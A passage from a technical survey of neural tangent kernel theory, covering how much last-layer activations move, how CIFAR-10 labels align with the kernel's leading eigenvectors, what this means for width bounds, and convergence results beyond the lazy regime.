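The last row is the total divided by the square root of the width. St-Arnaud and colleagues stress that the layer as a whole moves a lot even though each unit moves little, and they conclude that the usual division between lazy networks and networks that learn features is too simple.

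In the lazy regime, the activations should follow the same pattern as the weights, so some movement of the layer as a whole is expected. Tripling the width should have left the layer's total movement unchanged and cut the movement per unit by a factor of 1.7. Instead, the total more than doubled and the movement per unit rose by about a quarter. Perhaps the wider network trained further, or neither network was in the lazy regime, but two widths are too few to tell.

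Whether such movement matters for the linearisation depends on its size relative to the layer's starting length, which grows as √m. Suppose the layer starts with length c√m and moves a total distance D. The part of the kernel that comes from the output weights is the inner product of two such layers divided by m, and it changes by at most about 2cD/√m. This bound goes to zero as the network widens if D stays fixed. Here D/√m rose from 0.049 to 0.061 between these two widths, so the bound does not show that the kernel changes less in the wider network.

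St-Arnaud and colleagues also prove that, with probability one, the inner product of the last-layer activations for two inputs changes during training, however wide the network. This is compatible with a nearly constant kernel, because their result sets no minimum size for the change and the theorems on the kernel's constancy allow a change that shrinks with width.

### Labels that lie along the leading eigenvectors

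In the 512-unit run of Aich and colleagues, the loss approached its final value much faster than the kernel's smallest eigenvalue guarantees. Over the middle part of training, the excess over that final value shrank by about 1.5 per cent per step, or by a factor of e every 67 steps. The guaranteed rate is only a factor of e every 16,000 steps. Measuring the excess from the final loss instead of the true minimum makes the decay look somewhat faster than it was, but not by enough to explain the 240-fold difference.

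*Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* offers a reason. Write λᵢ and vᵢ for the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. A worst-case bound has to allow for labels that lie entirely along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. Ruchirinkil Marreddy and Chaoyue Liu measured where the labels of CIFAR-10 lie. They used a five-layer convolutional network with 32 to 256 channels and a five-layer fully connected network with 512 units per layer, and averaged over 500 batches of 100 images. Apart from the few largest eigenvalues, they found

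(vᵢ · y)² ∝ λᵢ² and (vᵢ · r(0))² ∝ λᵢ.

When one eigenvector's eigenvalue is 100 times smaller than another's, the squared component of the labels along it is 10,000 times smaller, and the squared component of the residual is 100 times smaller. This pattern held throughout training, even as the kernel changed.

If the relation for the residual holds, the training loss after t steps of size η is proportional to Σᵢ λᵢ(1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ, a sum over all the eigenvalues. Marreddy and Liu compared this formula with the training curve of the convolutional network on 1,000 images. The formula followed the curve closely, while the bound based on the smallest eigenvalue stayed almost flat.

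Near-duplicates explain at least part of the pattern. Two inputs at a small angle θ produce an eigenvalue λ of order θ, and its eigenvector is close to (1, −1)/√2 on that pair. The squared label component is then (y₁ − y₂)²/2. If similar inputs have similar labels, y₁ − y₂ is at most of order θ, so the squared component is at most of order θ², or λ². This bound explains why the component is small but doesn't establish the exact power. The same argument applies to the starting residual, since a randomly initialised network also gives similar outputs to similar inputs. The power there should therefore also be at least two, but the measured power is one, so something other than pairs of near-duplicates must contribute.

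For width bounds, alignment matters because it shortens the distance the weights have to travel. Suppose that (vᵢ · r(0))² = cλᵢ holds exactly for every i. Adding up over i gives ‖r(0)‖² = c Σλᵢ. The squared distance that the linearised network travels to fit the data is

Σᵢ (vᵢ · r(0))²/λᵢ = cn = ‖r(0)‖²/λ̄,

where λ̄ is the average eigenvalue. The worst case is ‖r(0)‖²/λ₀. For the usual ReLU network λ̄ is 1/2, so with λ₀ = 0.001 alignment would cut the squared distance by a factor of 500.

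The widths for smooth activations in the earlier sections are proportional to the squared distance divided by λ₀, so one of their two factors of 1/λ₀ would become 1/λ̄. The other would remain, because it comes from keeping the kernel's drift small compared with its smallest eigenvalue. To remove it, a proof would have to drop that requirement along directions where there is almost nothing to learn. Marreddy and Liu do not do this, so their width condition still depends strongly on the smallest eigenvalue.

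Alignment depends on the data as much as on the network. Random labels, like those in the experiment of Du and colleagues, do not systematically favour the leading eigenvectors. Alignment is also poor in the 16-point problem of Wenger and colleagues. They appear to have computed the labels before scaling the inputs to length one, so two inputs that point in almost the same direction can have quite different labels. The network then has to fit a large difference along its weakest eigenvector, which makes the problem much harder than its size suggests.

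### Fitting without staying linearised

Chen and colleagues, whose theorem covers deep ReLU classifiers, trained five-layer ReLU networks on two classes of CIFAR-10, with n between 100 and 10,000, and measured the smallest width that reached zero training error. This width grew far more slowly than n, and they describe the growth as polylogarithmic. Over that range of n, a width proportional to log³n would rise by a factor of 8, while one proportional to n², which Atanasov and colleagues' onset implies for learning polynomials, would rise by a factor of 10,000.

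These two rates don't conflict, because they concern different questions and different data. Zero training error in classification requires only the right sign on each image. Real image classes are also much easier to separate than random labels, for which Oymak and Soltanolkotabi needed about as many weights as examples. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their networks stayed near their linearisation, and there is little reason to expect this at the smallest width that works.

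Convergence theory has also begun to move beyond the lazy regime, so that weights need not stay near their starting values. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, proves that gradient descent with ordinary step sizes reaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, from almost every starting point. The theorem covers networks built from common blocks, including a form of the transformer. Wang also shows that stationary points outside an exceptional set of measure zero are global minima. The suitable step size depends on the depth and the narrowest layers, whereas the step sizes in lazy-regime proofs usually depend on the largest width. The theorem does not establish that the trained network resembles a linear model, and in general the network won't.

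Networks in practical use can easily depart from their linearisation, because they are deep, their step sizes are often large, and many of them are trained on cross-entropy. Their designers also have little reason to prevent this. In the experiments of Atanasov and colleagues, residual networks that learned features had lower test error on CIFAR than lazy ones, though they also cite work in which the lazy regime did better, depending on the structure of the task.
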